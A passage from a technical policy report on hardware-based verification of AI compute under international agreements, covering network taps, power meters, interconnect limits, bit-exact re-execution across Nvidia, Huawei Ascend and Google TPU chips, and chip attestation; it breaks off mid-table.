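Using instructions and counters also brings back the trust problem, since the verifier would have to trust that the chip runs the instructions it receives and reports its counters accurately. Reading memory is more promising. Nvidia lets other companies' devices read an accelerator's memory directly, although its confidential computing currently blocks this. Huawei and Google would have to offer similar access for this to work on their chips.

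The most practical place for a guarantee processor may be the network card, which handles traffic between a server and the rest of the cluster. The card has access to this traffic, can read the accelerator's memory, and does not have to come from the chip's maker. Amazon, for example, uses its own cards in systems built around Nvidia's chips. Petrie and Aarne propose a stronger version, called an interlock, in which everything that enters or leaves the accelerator has to pass through hardware that the guarantee processor can inspect. The verifier would then not have to trust what happens inside the accelerator. But traffic on the direct links between accelerators may bypass the network card, so the interlock has to cover those links too.

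The enclosure also depends on the chip, because it has to fit the server and let the heat out. It could surround a single chip or a whole rack. A rack-sized enclosure would need less redesign for each accelerator, but technicians would have to open it for repairs. Four security devices from IBM and Private Machines hold the highest US rating for enclosures that respond to tampering, and nobody has publicly broken them. But they protect small processors that give off far less heat than an AI chip. A tamper-evident enclosure would probably be easier to build.

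Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept an extra cost of 1% to 2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations demanded it, and up to 20% with high-level political support.

### Power meters and other analog sensors

Every accelerator, whoever made it, draws more power when it works harder. Petrie and Aarne note that power readings are difficult to falsify without physical changes, which makes them a good check on other evidence. If a prover declares that a cluster was idle overnight and the meter shows nearly full power, the verifier can see the problem without knowing anything about the chips.

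To estimate how much work chips are doing, the verifier first has to run known jobs on sample chips and record their power draw when idle, during inference and during training. It has to repeat this calibration for every chip model, and again when new firmware or cooling changes the readings. As with teardowns, the sample chips should come from working racks.

Using the wrong calibration can cause large errors. If a verifier used the H100's ratio of computing power to electricity to estimate the computing power of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, the estimate would be about twice what the chips there provide. Even a 5% calibration error for a cluster of 100,000 chips could cause the verifier to overlook as much work as 5,000 chips do.

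Power readings might also reveal what kind of work the chips are doing. Cankaya cites a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which an AI inspector used readings of power, utilisation, memory, clock speed and temperature to distinguish training from inference and estimate the model's size. That result only partly supports monitoring from outside the chip, because utilisation and clock speed normally come from the chip's own software. A state that controls the software could falsify them, and the inspector would then have much less data to rely on.

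Sensors outside a data centre can provide only rough evidence of its operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, describes power draw, heat and network bandwidth at the perimeter as giving "some clues". It would require owners to switch off AI hardware if the available methods could not verify its use, and inspectors or other approved checks would confirm that it stayed off. A power meter could confirm this for any accelerator, even one it had not been calibrated for, because the expected reading would be close to zero.

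Cankaya's system would also use radio and acoustic sensors to guard the perimeter, raising an alarm if a server gave off suspicious signals. These sensors would not measure computation, so they would need far less adjustment for each chip.

### From the building's edge to the links between chips

The difference between accelerators matters most when a tap is inside the cluster. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* gives figures for a unit of 256 Nvidia H100-generation chips. Serving a language model to customers produces about 0.77 gigabits per second at the unit's outside connection. The unit's links for sharing training data with other units can carry 204,800 gigabits per second, more than 250,000 times as much.

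Taps at the edge are therefore cheap. Even if a data centre with 200,000 chips had 100 times the estimated outside traffic, the equipment would cost about $885,000, or roughly 0.01% of the $9.3 billion cost of Colossus 1, xAI's large AI data centre. But the cost estimate depends on the traffic at the edge, and nobody has published a detailed breakdown of that traffic for a real AI data centre. The gateway paper's lead author also produced the cost estimate, so the two works don't independently support each other.

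Inside the cluster, the verifier could record only a random sample of the traffic. Splitters would cover every optical link, and a switch would connect one link at a time to the recording equipment. The prover would not know which link was being recorded. Capturing 0.01% of the traffic between units would add about 0.2% to the units' cost. Even a small piece of captured data can be revealing, because the numbers exchanged during training are effectively unique to one step of one run.

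This method works only if light can reach the splitter, and the main accelerator families differ greatly in this respect.

| Place | Type of link | Main difficulty for a tap |
|---|---|---|
| Edge of the building, any chip | Ethernet on optical fibre | Messages hidden in the models' output |
| Inside an Nvidia NVL72 rack | NVLink on copper cables | A splitter cannot divide the signal |
| Between Nvidia units | Optical fibre, of two kinds | Volume of data, and weak light on some links |
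| Inside a Google TPU pod | Copper within small groups, two-way fibre between them | Little light to spare |
| Inside a Huawei Ascend 960 unit | UnifiedBus, with optical links | Missing technical information |

Nvidia's NVLink sends electrical signals over copper cables, and a splitter can only divide light. A tap on copper has to receive the signal, decode it and send it on. Nvidia could add a copying function to its NVLink switches. Another option is to insert signal repeaters that make a digital copy, but current repeaters each add about 60 nanoseconds of delay, and their makers would have to add an output for the copy. Cankaya expects either approach to need at least a year before manufacturing could begin. A modified switch would also make a Chinese verifier depend on Nvidia hardware, a dependence that outside monitoring is supposed to avoid.

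Nvidia plans to extend its copper-linked groups from 72 chips to 576, which would enlarge the blind spot. Cankaya considers the loss tolerable because taps at the edge and on the storage network would still capture instructions, training data and saved models. Storage taps would add about 0.3% to 0.5% to the data centre's cost.

*Google's optical links.* Google sends light in both directions through the same fibre, which halves the number of optical switches it needs. The parts that separate the two directions absorb some of the light and the switches absorb more, so too little may remain for a splitter. Google could install conventional one-way optics, but it would then need twice as many switches unless faster links made up the difference.

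The size of Google's pods makes this a serious gap. A single pod can contain more than 9,000 TPUs, or about 20,000 H100-equivalents if they are seventh-generation chips. Cankaya warns that a frontier training run could take place inside one pod without sending traffic through the taps on the links between pods.

Huawei's UnifiedBus links are the least examined of the three. Cankaya's estimates of cost and light loss cover Nvidia's and Google's systems but not Huawei's. Because the Ascend 960 units use optical links, splitters might work in places where Nvidia's copper links rule them out. To find out, a verifier would need Huawei to disclose how much light each link can lose, how the link encodes the signal and how it arranges the data. None of this is as sensitive as a chip's design, and inspectors could measure some of it themselves.

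A tap can record raw bits without understanding the protocol. But a hash of those bits is useful only if the prover can later reproduce them exactly, and data centres rarely keep the routing information wrapped around each message. The tap therefore has to separate each message from its routing information, or the parties have to store the routing information as well, which Cankaya estimates would roughly triple the verifier's storage. Commercial equipment already does this separation on Ethernet. NVLink and UnifiedBus would each need a separate reader, which the verifier would have to update when the maker changed the protocol.

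Makers also differ in whether they encrypt the links between their accelerators. Cankaya lists Google, Amazon, AMD, Cerebras and Groq among those that do not, while Nvidia is moving towards encrypting NVLink. He does not list Huawei. Ordinary encryption is manageable because the owner can keep the keys and give them to the evaluation environment later. Confidential computing is harder to handle because the hardware may hide the keys even from the owner and then discard them. It would help verify work from within the chip, but it could prevent a tap from checking that work. An agreement that used both methods would have to require the hardware to preserve the keys in a form that inspectors could use.

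The optical parts are also moving closer to the chips. Most data-centre optics today are plug-in modules, which a technician can replace with ones better suited to taps. In co-packaged optics, the part that turns electrical signals into light sits in the same package as the chip. Huawei describes its Ascend 960 unit as the first to use near-packaged optics, an intermediate design that usually places this part on the circuit board beside the chip. In both designs, the light still leaves through a fibre, so a verifier could probably attach a splitter. But if the link had too little light to spare for the splitter, replacing the optics might mean replacing the whole board or chip.

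Faster links also need stronger light. In results that Cankaya compares, laboratory receivers for the next generation of links need about three times as much light as those for current links. A splitter that diverts a tenth of the light would probably no longer supply enough to a monitoring device without an amplifier. Diverting more would weaken the working link, and data from Meta's data centres suggest that diverting even a tenth would measurably increase failures across a large fleet.

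### Limiting traffic without reading it

A verifier could avoid most problems with protocols and encryption by measuring only how much data passes between groups of chips. In ordinary large-scale training, the groups repeatedly exchange updates to the whole model. In inference, each group can process its own customers' requests while exchanging little data with the others. A low limit on traffic between groups would therefore permit inference but make large training runs extremely slow.

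*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) tested a proposed limit of one megabyte per second on traffic between servers, using two servers with two Nvidia A100s each. Training sent about one gigabyte per second between the servers, while text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation came closest to the limit, with peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second. Loading a model at the start exceeded the limit, so an agreement would need an exception for that.

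They also tried to evade the limit with DiLoCo, a training method in which each server works alone for hundreds of steps before sharing its progress. Total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the monitor still detected the run because each exchange caused a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes per second. But the monitor was ordinary software on the prover's machines, and the two researchers call it trivially easy to fool. They did not test reinforcement learning, which might stay below the limit because it involves a lot of inference and little conventional training.

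The same limit would affect each accelerator family differently, because it doesn't restrict training inside a group. If the limit applied only between a maker's largest units, an Nvidia owner could train on 72 chips in one rack. A Huawei owner could train on up to 4,096 chips, or roughly 4,000 H100-equivalents if the Ascend 960 doubles the 950's performance as planned. A Google pod would offer about five times that computing power. To treat them equally, an agreement would have to set the group size in computing power and divide the larger units. Huawei and Google might then have to give up some of the fast connections that make those units useful.

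### What engineers have built

The basic components of monitoring devices outside the chip are already in commercial use. The Frankfurt stock exchange, for example, uses 60 devices to copy and time-stamp trading data, because regulators need a reliable record of what traders did. Work on adapting this equipment to AI agreements has just begun.

| Part | What exists |
|---|---|
| Network taps for AI hardware | Physical prototypes by Ulyssean (2025) and the engineering firm Amodo Design (2026) |
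| Traffic limits | The four-chip software test, and a hardware prototype by Amodo |
| Cleaning traffic of hidden messages | A programmable switch built by researchers at Rice University, which trusts a single operator |
| The complete gateway | A design and a partial software simulation at about 39 megabits per second |
| Memory checks | Early experiments by Amodo |
| FlexHEG | A prototype that measures power |
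| Cankaya's complete system | A design |

The gateway simulation ran about 2,500 times too slowly to keep up with a single 100-gigabit link, but it was a simple program, and the Rice switch has handled traffic at full speed. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, using one AI server and one verification computer. Putting an Ascend or a TPU in that server would directly test whether the design works with any accelerator.

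Such a test would not address the hardest practical work. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* cites a progress review by Amodo, which found that the algorithms for checking recorded work had advanced well, but that the secure installation of taps, the physical security of sites and the protection of the computers that rerun the work were not on track. These tasks mostly concern buildings, cables and guards, so they are equally unfinished for Nvidia and Ascend chips.

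## How can a verifier rerun work done on a chip it does not own or trust?

If a verifier reruns declared work on a different kind of chip from the prover's, the results will usually differ slightly because each design rounds numbers in its own way. The verifier can accept small differences, which allows some cheating, or it can try to reproduce the original chip's rounding exactly. Researchers have done both with Nvidia chips, but nobody seems to have published a test on a Huawei Ascend.

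### How re-execution works

Re-execution started as a way to check training. Baker and colleagues build on a 2021 method called proof-of-learning and on a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit. During training, the developer regularly saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. The verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random, retrains from the earlier one on the declared data and checks that the result comes close to the later one. In Shavit's version, the AI chips would also log some values securely, so the verifier would have to trust the chips. Cankaya's recent design takes its records from network taps instead.

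The taps' hashes fix each record's contents in advance, so the prover cannot make up a record after seeing which ones the verifier picked. For each record picked, the prover gives the trusted cluster the prompts and answers, the model's weights and a description of the chips and software it used. The cluster then runs the model again on the same prompts. In Baker and colleagues' version, the verifier supplies and operates the cluster's computers, while the prover controls the room around them, so it can block radio signals, inspect the cables and stop staff from taking storage devices out.

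Rerunning an answer takes less computing time than writing it. A language model writes one token at a time, but the verifier already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens in parallel. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that this is often three to five times as fast as writing the answer.

A matching rerun does not fully prove that the work took place, because a prover might construct a record that passes without doing the training it describes. For example, it could join checkpoints from two training runs, and a random sample of segments would probably miss the join. It could also write "training" code that replaces the weights with values hidden in the data. Baker and colleagues would make both attacks harder by requiring random starting weights and a random order of training data. They would also check every segment for abrupt jumps in the weights, and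 test whether each checkpoint has memorised the data used just before it. None of these defences depends on the make of chip, but researchers have tested them very little. A random data order also doesn't work when a model generates its own training data as it learns, as in some reinforcement learning.

### Why two chips give different answers

Most AI models use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. In single precision, the 32-bit version, the numbers near 100 million are 8 apart. Two sums that are equal on paper can therefore give different results:

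(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

In the upper sum, the computer has to store 100,000,001 before it subtracts. The nearest number it can store is 100,000,000, so the 1 disappears.

Each output of a neural-network layer is a sum of many products, often thousands, and an AI chip divides the sum among units that work in parallel. The rounding depends on the order in which the chip adds the products. The chip's circuits fix part of this order. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) explains that the A100's matrix unit adds eight 16-bit products at a time to a running total and drops any digits that fall outside a fixed window. Other generations of Nvidia chips do this differently.

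A software library picks the small program, called a kernel, that runs each operation, and its choice depends on the chip and the size of the matrices. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used an automatic tuner to look for the fastest settings for nine matrix sizes. The tuner chose the same settings for an A100, an L40S and an H100 for only three of the nine sizes.

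The choice of kernel also depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests a chip processes together, so an answer can change because other customers sent requests at the same moment. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters received the same prompt 1,000 times, with random word choice switched off, and produced 80 different answers.

Shorter number formats make the rounding coarser. BF16, a common 16-bit format, cannot store the number 257. Zhu, Thai and colleagues found in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) that the main kernels on both Nvidia and AMD chips do most of their arithmetic in 32 bits. Most of the error arises afterwards, when a kernel rounds its result to 16 bits before passing it on.

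Huawei has its own 8-bit and 4-bit number formats. The 8-bit format, HiF8, keeps more digits for numbers near 1 than for very large or very small ones, while each of Nvidia's 8-bit formats keeps the same number of digits over nearly its whole range. In the 4-bit format, HiF4, a block of 64 numbers shares one main scaling factor, while Nvidia's NVFP4 has a factor for every 16. According to *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026), an Ascend processing element can multiply and add a block of 64 in one operation. A verifier could store such numbers in a wider format without losing digits. But to match an Ascend's results exactly, it would also have to add them in the same groups and round at the same points.

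When two possible next tokens have nearly equal scores, tiny differences between chips can change which one is picked, and the rest of the answer may then be completely different. Cooper and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which reasoning models diverged on almost every problem within about the first 100 tokens. A verifier can avoid this by feeding the recorded answer into the model and checking each token separately, so that one mismatch does not affect later checks.

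A verifier needs a record of the exact input, including any text that the prover's software adds, because a difference in input can be mistaken for a difference in hardware. The standard template for Llama 3.2, for example, inserts the current date into each prompt. When Cooper and colleagues ran tests over two calendar days, up to 37.6% of the prompts gave different answers on chips that would otherwise have agreed.

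### Matching within a tolerance

The simplest response to rounding is to allow for it. Karvonen and colleagues do this with a score for each token. A language model gives every possible next token a number, and the software adds a random amount to each and picks the highest total. If the verifier knows the seed of the random-number generator, it can add the same amounts and should nearly always pick the same token. If it picks a different one, the score is:

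score = total of the verifier's token − total of the recorded token

Suppose the verifier's best token has a total of 7.31. If the recorded token has a total of 7.30, rounding could easily explain the choice. A total of 4.30 would suggest a different model, a different setting or tampering. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with what hardware produces in an honest run.

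The tests used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, generating about a million tokens for each set-up. The honest set-ups ran on Nvidia A100 and H200 chips, and more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The table shows how many tokens the verifier needed to reliably detect four undeclared changes when the honest results came from both kinds of chip.

| Undeclared change | Two 8-billion-parameter models | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
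|---|---|---|
| Weights cut from 16 to 4 bits | 100–500 | A few thousand |
| Wrong random seed | 100–500 | A few thousand |
| Stored context cut to 8 bits | 1,000–5,000 | Detected, but exact number not given |
| Slightly more random word choice (temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0) | At most a few thousand | Not reliably detected |

When the verifier used the same chip and software as the prover, it could detect all four changes in every model with a few thousand tokens. Giving more weight to rare, large mismatches also helped with the hardest case. When the prover also sent a compressed sample of the model's internal values, the verifier could detect 4-bit weights in the two smaller models after about two tokens.

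The experiment covered two generations of chips from one company. An Ascend and an H100 may differ more than those chips did, and the verifier would have to measure by how much. Karvonen and colleagues set their tolerance using results from trusted hardware, but an American verifier would have no such results for Ascend. If Huawei helped the prover, it could supply software that made honest Ascend results noisier than necessary, and the verifier might then set the tolerance too wide. Software can also cause this problem without any intent to deceive. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the outputs of one common program for running models differed so much from those of the reference program that the researchers left it out of their main comparison.

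### What a tolerance lets through

If a verifier tolerates the normal rounding differences between chips, a cheat can make any change whose effect is smaller than those differences without being detected. Cankaya measured the effects of several changes as multiples of the normal difference between an A100 and an H100. While the model processed its input, switching between two 4-bit formats produced 26.7 times the normal difference, and changing the method of computing attention produced 10.5 times. Changing the batch size produced only 1.08 times, so a verifier using a different type of chip could not detect it.

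If a change in batch size goes undetected, a prover could declare 16 requests per batch, run 17, and use the extra place for secret work. About 6% of the cluster's output would then be undeclared. A tolerance also lets an owner hide messages in the model's choice of words and leak them past the gateway.

Whether this matters depends on the agreement. A rerun that allows a tolerance would reveal a prover that ran a very different model from the one it declared, but it would be much weaker evidence that the prover ran nothing else at the same time.

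### Can a verifier get an exact match?

Requiring an exact match removes these hiding places, and Cankaya found that getting one requires less than many researchers had assumed. Repeated runs on the same model of Nvidia chip, with the same software and settings, gave bit-for-bit identical results, except in a few kernels that add partial results in whatever order they finish. Results also matched between cards of the same type from two cloud companies, and between an H100 and an H200, which share a design.

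To repeat a result exactly, the verifier needs to know the type of chip, the model's weights, the software versions, how the prover split the model among its chips, and the batch size. Only the batch size changes while the model runs, so the prover has to record one extra number per batch. The secret 17th request in the example would then usually cause a mismatch.

The verifier can use a different kind of chip. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of an Nvidia chip. For the feed-forward block of the Qwen3 4B model, it exactly reproduced the results of A100, L40, L40S and H100 chips when both the program and the chips used Nvidia's open-source kernels. In a test of the attention block on an A100, all 71 million values matched. The main failure involved short inputs on the H100. At 100 tokens, Nvidia's standard library used a proprietary kernel,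 and 37.9% of the values in one layer's output were wrong.

The program covers only Nvidia chips, although other researchers have measured how AMD's matrix units round. An Ascend version would need the same kind of measurements. Cankaya fed every possible 32-bit input to one of Nvidia's special functions and stored the results in a four-gigabyte table. Someone with an Ascend chip could do much the same without Huawei's help. The verifier would also need to know which kernels Huawei's software uses and in what order they add numbers, and finding this out would be much easier if Huawei disclosed it.

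Training is harder to reproduce exactly than inference, which is all Cankaya tested, because some training kernels still add partial results in an unpredictable order. Replacements with a fixed order exist, and an agreement could require them.

### Changing the software so that chips agree

The prover could instead change its software so that different chips give the same answer. Cooper and colleagues wrote kernels that always add in the same order and use only operations with standardised rounding. An A100, an L40S and an H100 gave identical results in all seven tests. An earlier method, which used 32-bit arithmetic and Nvidia's usual library, did not produce the same result on all three chips in any of the tests. The new kernels cover the layers that do most of the computing, but not attention or several smaller steps.

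Exact agreement of this kind slows computation. Cooper and colleagues' kernels ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as the earlier method, which was itself slow. Zhu and colleagues found that running a model entirely in 32 bits made each token take 4.2 to 13.1 times as long. Their faster alternative increased the time per token by 70% to 120%, but it aims only to keep errors too small to change the answer. Few developers would accept such delays on all their work.

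The Ascend 910A, an older chip, has no matrix units for 32-bit numbers, according to *SGEMM-cube* (2025), which describes a way to approximate 32-bit results with several 16-bit multiplications. An agreement that required standard 32-bit arithmetic would therefore be an especially heavy burden for owners of these chips.

Whole numbers avoid the rounding problem because adding them gives the same total in any order. Baker and colleagues consider converting models to integers the simplest solution. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes software that gave identical results on a CPU and a GPU. For an image model, the integer and floating-point versions selected the same pixels, but their underlying scores differed by up to 0.049. The prover would therefore have to use the integer version for its real work, because rerunning a floating-point job in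 integers would give only an approximate match.

Integer arithmetic still needs careful rules. Suppose a format stops at 127 and the chip replaces anything larger with 127. Then 127 + 50 − 50 gives 77 when calculated from left to right, but 127 if the chip combines the last two numbers first. Results can also vary if the software chooses its scale from the largest value in the batch. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) tested such a method on a system that turns text into lists of numbers, and the results changed by up to 0.03 depending on the other inputs. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, changing the batch size changed the results by only about 0.0000001.

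### Whose chip should do the rerun?

Suppose an American verifier wants to check work that a Chinese company ran on Huawei Ascend chips. If the verifier reruns the work on Ascends, an altered chip might detect the test and confirm a false record. If it uses Nvidia chips, the results will match only approximately, even if the record is accurate. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to limit these problems.

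| Option | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Port the prover's code to the verifier's chips | A rerun on hardware the verifier trusts | Results match only approximately, unless the software is built to agree |
| Model the prover's chip | An estimate of how fast it should run and how much power it should use | Does not check the answer itself |
| Emulate the prover's chip | A possible exact match on trusted hardware | High cost, and detailed knowledge of the chip |
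| Compare several kinds of chip | Evidence that no single chip is giving false results | Small differences remain |

Some of the work of porting code to another chip may already be done. DeepSeek, for example, trains largely on Nvidia chips and runs finished models on Ascend chips, so it needs code for both. A model developed only for Chinese chips would take more effort to port. The prover's engineers would have to do much of the porting, because they know the code, and the verifier would then have to check that the new version does the same job.

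Baker and colleagues propose modelling the chip to estimate how long a declared job should take, and using physical measurements to check whether the chips did anything else. A false chip specification could mislead the verifier, who would therefore have to test the chip's real speed or examine its circuits.

An expert told Baker and colleagues that emulating an AI chip costs about 10,000 times as much as running it, which would make emulation practical only on a very small scale. Cankaya's estimate is far lower, probably because his program imitates only the chip's rounding. He considers a daily sample of 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. The sample needs about 3.8 billion billion operations, which three modern server processors could perform in a day. Also imitating the order in which the chip adds numbers would take at least ten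 times as much computation.

Sampling might make even the higher figure practical. An H100 performing 400 trillion operations per second would need about 2.6 hours for the same sample. If the daily check required 10,000 times as much computation, it would take as much computing power as 1,100 H100s running all day, or about 1% of a data centre with 100,000 of them. The same sample would take a smaller share of a larger site's computing power.

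A verifier could check an Ascend by running the same test on it, an Nvidia chip and perhaps an AMD chip. The results would not match exactly, but a large difference would show that something was wrong with at least one of the chips. The verifier could also put the Ascends in its own secure servers, with processors and network equipment from suppliers it trusts. It would need only enough Ascends to copy one unit of the prover's cluster.

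In Cankaya's inspection system, a small, simple computer that the verifier trusts sends the inputs to the untrusted Ascend chip. It withholds the result that the prover declared, to keep an altered chip from copying it, and then compares that result with the Ascend's. The protection is incomplete because the prover also supplies the weights and prompts and could hide the expected result in them.

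The best available check is probably to rerun the work on two chips. The verifier can rerun it on an Ascend, without giving that chip the declared result, and check for an exact match. It can also rerun the work on a trusted Nvidia chip and check that the results approximately agree. To pass both checks with a false record, the prover would need an altered Ascend in the verifier's own cluster and a false result close enough to the true one that the difference looks like rounding error. Even then, the prover would risk being caught if the verifier also checked a few samples by emulation.

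Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually let a verifier check work regardless of which chip ran it. The prover would compute a proof that a certain model produced a certain output, and the verifier could check the proof without seeing the model's weights. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, about 30 A100s could prove 3,200 such passes a day, but frontier models are much larger. These proofs also use integers, and reproducing a chip's floating-point rounding inside a proof remains an open problem.

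### Could an American verifier legally run Ascend chips?

US export rules could hinder a verifier from rerunning work on Chinese chips. On 13 May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that administers the rules, issued guidance on advanced Chinese AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. The agency believes companies probably broke US rules when they designed or made these chips with American technology. Anyone who uses, buys or services them without permission therefore risks penalties. The agency's first announcement mentioned use "anywhere in the world", but it soon removed those words.

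The guidance makes an exception for people who obtain a chip solely to analyse its technical capabilities, for example by taking it apart. Measuring how a single Ascend rounds numbers would probably qualify. Running a cluster of Ascends for years to check another country's records goes well beyond such analysis, so a verifier would be wise to get a licence or written permission.

The guidance should not be a serious obstacle once an agreement exists, because a government that signed the agreement could also authorise its own inspectors. The guidance matters more beforehand, because American companies and universities would have to do much of the early testing and may avoid Ascend servers rather than risk a penalty. That risk and Huawei's shortage of chips for customers outside China could help explain the lack of published Ascend tests. A licence for a small research cluster would let American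 researchers measure how far Ascend and Nvidia results differ before negotiators have to agree on a tolerance.

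## Do company-designed chips such as Google's TPU fit the existing designs?

Custom chips such as Google's TPU are about as easy to count and to monitor from the edge of a data centre as Nvidia's, because most of them are made by TSMC and use high-bandwidth memory. Checks that rely on a chip's maker for evidence about another company are harder to apply to the TPU, because Google designs the chip, signs its firmware, owns most of the data centres that use it and trains its Gemini models there. A few start-ups make even less conventional digital chips, including some without high-bandwidth memory and one that can run only a single model.

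### When the chip's maker is also its user

Evidence about an Nvidia cluster often comes from three companies. Nvidia records the sale, a cloud company bills for the chip-hours, and the developer declares the training run, so a false declaration has to match two sets of records outside the developer's control. Ansari rates cloud billing data as usable for monitoring today. He cites classifiers that recognised AI training from cluster data with 95% accuracy, although nobody was trying to evade detection. But such records do not cover computers that a company runs for itself. Google presumably keeps similar logs when it trains Gemini on its own TPUs, but Google is then the prover, so its logs are not independent evidence. Rules requiring cloud companies to check their customers' identities do not help either, because a company using its own computers has no customer to check.

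*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that chip designers might welcome monitoring features that help them enforce their terms of service. Nvidia, for example, forbids some uses of its gaming chips in AI training. Google has no such reason to monitor its own use of TPUs, because it would be enforcing the terms against itself. A developer who wanted to falsify an H100's attestation without breaking the chip's security would also need Nvidia's help, while Google could falsify a TPU's alone, with fewer people having to keep the secret. Huawei is in the same position when it uses Ascend chips in its own data centre at Horinger.

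However, Google now supplies more TPUs to other companies. According to Vahdat's *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (2026), Google has nearly 100 TPU customers, some of which install the chips in their own data centres. Anthropic plans to use "multiple gigawatts" of TPUs in 2027, according to ITPro's *Google Cloud is more confident than ever in its AI strength*. These arrangements give a verifier contracts, deliveries and a second company's records to compare.

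Even a TPU that Google never sells contains parts from other companies. Google's latest training chip, the TPU 8t, has 216 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which would be six stacks of 36 gigabytes each. A full pod of 9,600 chips would then need 57,600 stacks. If Google built an undeclared pod, the memory makers' delivery records would include stacks that its declared chips didn't account for, and TSMC's records would include extra dies.

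### What Google's security hardware can prove

Google has most of the features that on-chip checks need. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google*, last updated in 2024, describes how Google uses Caliptra, the open root-of-trust design, to measure and attest to the firmware on CPUs, GPUs and TPUs. A separate chip, Titan, which uses the open OpenTitan design, checks each machine's start-up software and gives the machine a cryptographic identity. Google uses these identities to keep unapproved machines out of its fleet, so it already has much of what an inspector would want in a chip registry.

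But Google's attestation mostly serves Google. The most detailed public example is Private AI Compute, a service that runs Gemini models on private data from people's phones. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) dates the necessary TPU security features to the sixth generation, called Trillium. The servers establish trust in roughly four steps:

1. The server reports which software it loaded, using keys that the factory tied to its Titan chip.
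2. Google's internal systems compare the report with reference values that Google keeps.
3. If the values match, Borg Prime, the central system that schedules work across Google's network, issues a signed token that expires after a time.
4. Other servers accept the token and do not check the original report themselves.

An outsider would therefore have to take Google's word for the comparison in the second step. Google publishes hashes of the service's software in a public ledger. In November 2025 it also promised to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence, but gave no date.

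Google paid the security company NCC Group to review the service, and ten consultants spent 100 working days on it. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, concluded that it protects users well against a rogue employee but not against Google as a whole, which could, for instance, have Borg Prime issue a false token to an altered server. They consider this unavoidable, because a chip has to work on unencrypted data and its designer can always add a hidden way to get that data out. Methods for computing on encrypted data are still many orders of magnitude too slow for AI.

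The same weakness would affect an agreement. If Borg Prime can vouch for a server that leaks private messages, it can also vouch for one that runs undeclared training. Google Cloud's security architecture treats rogue insiders and outside attackers as threats, but not Google itself. It also lists tapping an Ethernet cable as an attack. A verifier's network tap physically does the same thing, so Google would have to make an exception for the verifier's tap.

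The TPU 8tx, which Google announced on 9 November 2026, gives outsiders somewhat more assurance. Gibson (2026), in *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI*, reports that it is the first cloud TPU system with confidential computing enforced by hardware. The system connects the TPU 8t chip to an AMD server processor, which checks each accelerator's identity and security settings before letting it access protected memory. Faking an attestation might then require help from AMD as well as Google. That would be real progress for a business customer, but it would reassure a Chinese verifier less, because both companies are American and subject to the same government.

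TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that important details of the security design remain unpublished. Google is selling the 8tx, the confidential version, for inference, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its largest training runs would more likely use ordinary 8t pods, whose host processor is Google's own Axion. The clusters that most need checking under an agreement may therefore not use the 8tx.

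### How the other makers compare

Nvidia's attestation is easier for outsiders to use. A customer who rents an H100 can check its attestation against reference values that Nvidia publishes, so the data centre's owner does not have to do the checking. Google itself has relied on Nvidia's attestation. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) describes the confidential accelerators that Google offers its cloud customers, and all of them are Nvidia GPUs, including those that process data for Apple. In one of these services, Intel rather than Google can verify the attestation before a customer releases its encryption keys. A verifier could copy that division of roles, although Intel's check covers the server processor and provides little evidence of what the accelerator computed.

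Amazon builds security into the server around its Trainium chips. Its Nitro hardware controls how the server starts and keeps Amazon's own staff out of customers' data, and customers can obtain a signed measurement of the software their virtual machine loaded. A verifier learns much less from this measurement than from one that covers the accelerator's firmware. In 2024 Amazon also announced plans to encrypt data all the way to the second-generation Trainium.

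Microsoft started its confidential AI service in 2024 with Nvidia's H100 rather than its own accelerator, Maia. AMD advertises firmware checks and encrypted links between chips for its Instinct MI350 accelerators. AMD is also more like Nvidia than Google in that it sells its accelerators to other companies, which leaves useful sales records.

AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the Caliptra project in 2022. If all four used its design in their AI chips, experts from both sides of an agreement could review one open design instead of four secret ones. But a company's support for the project does not prove that a particular Maia or Instinct chip contains the design. Each maker also connects it to different circuits and signs its own firmware, and would have to add software that records the chip's jobs.

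### Digital chips outside the usual supply chain

Some start-ups avoid high-bandwidth memory by storing the model's weights on the processor itself. This makes answers faster, because the chip does not have to fetch them from separate memory for every token. The table compares three such chips with the TPU 8t.

| Chip | Foundry | Where the weights are during use | Can it train large models? |
|---|---|---|---|
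| Google TPU 8t | TSMC | 216 GB of high-bandwidth memory | Yes |
| Groq, first generation | GlobalFoundries, 14 nm | 0.23 GB of memory on the chip | Not practically |
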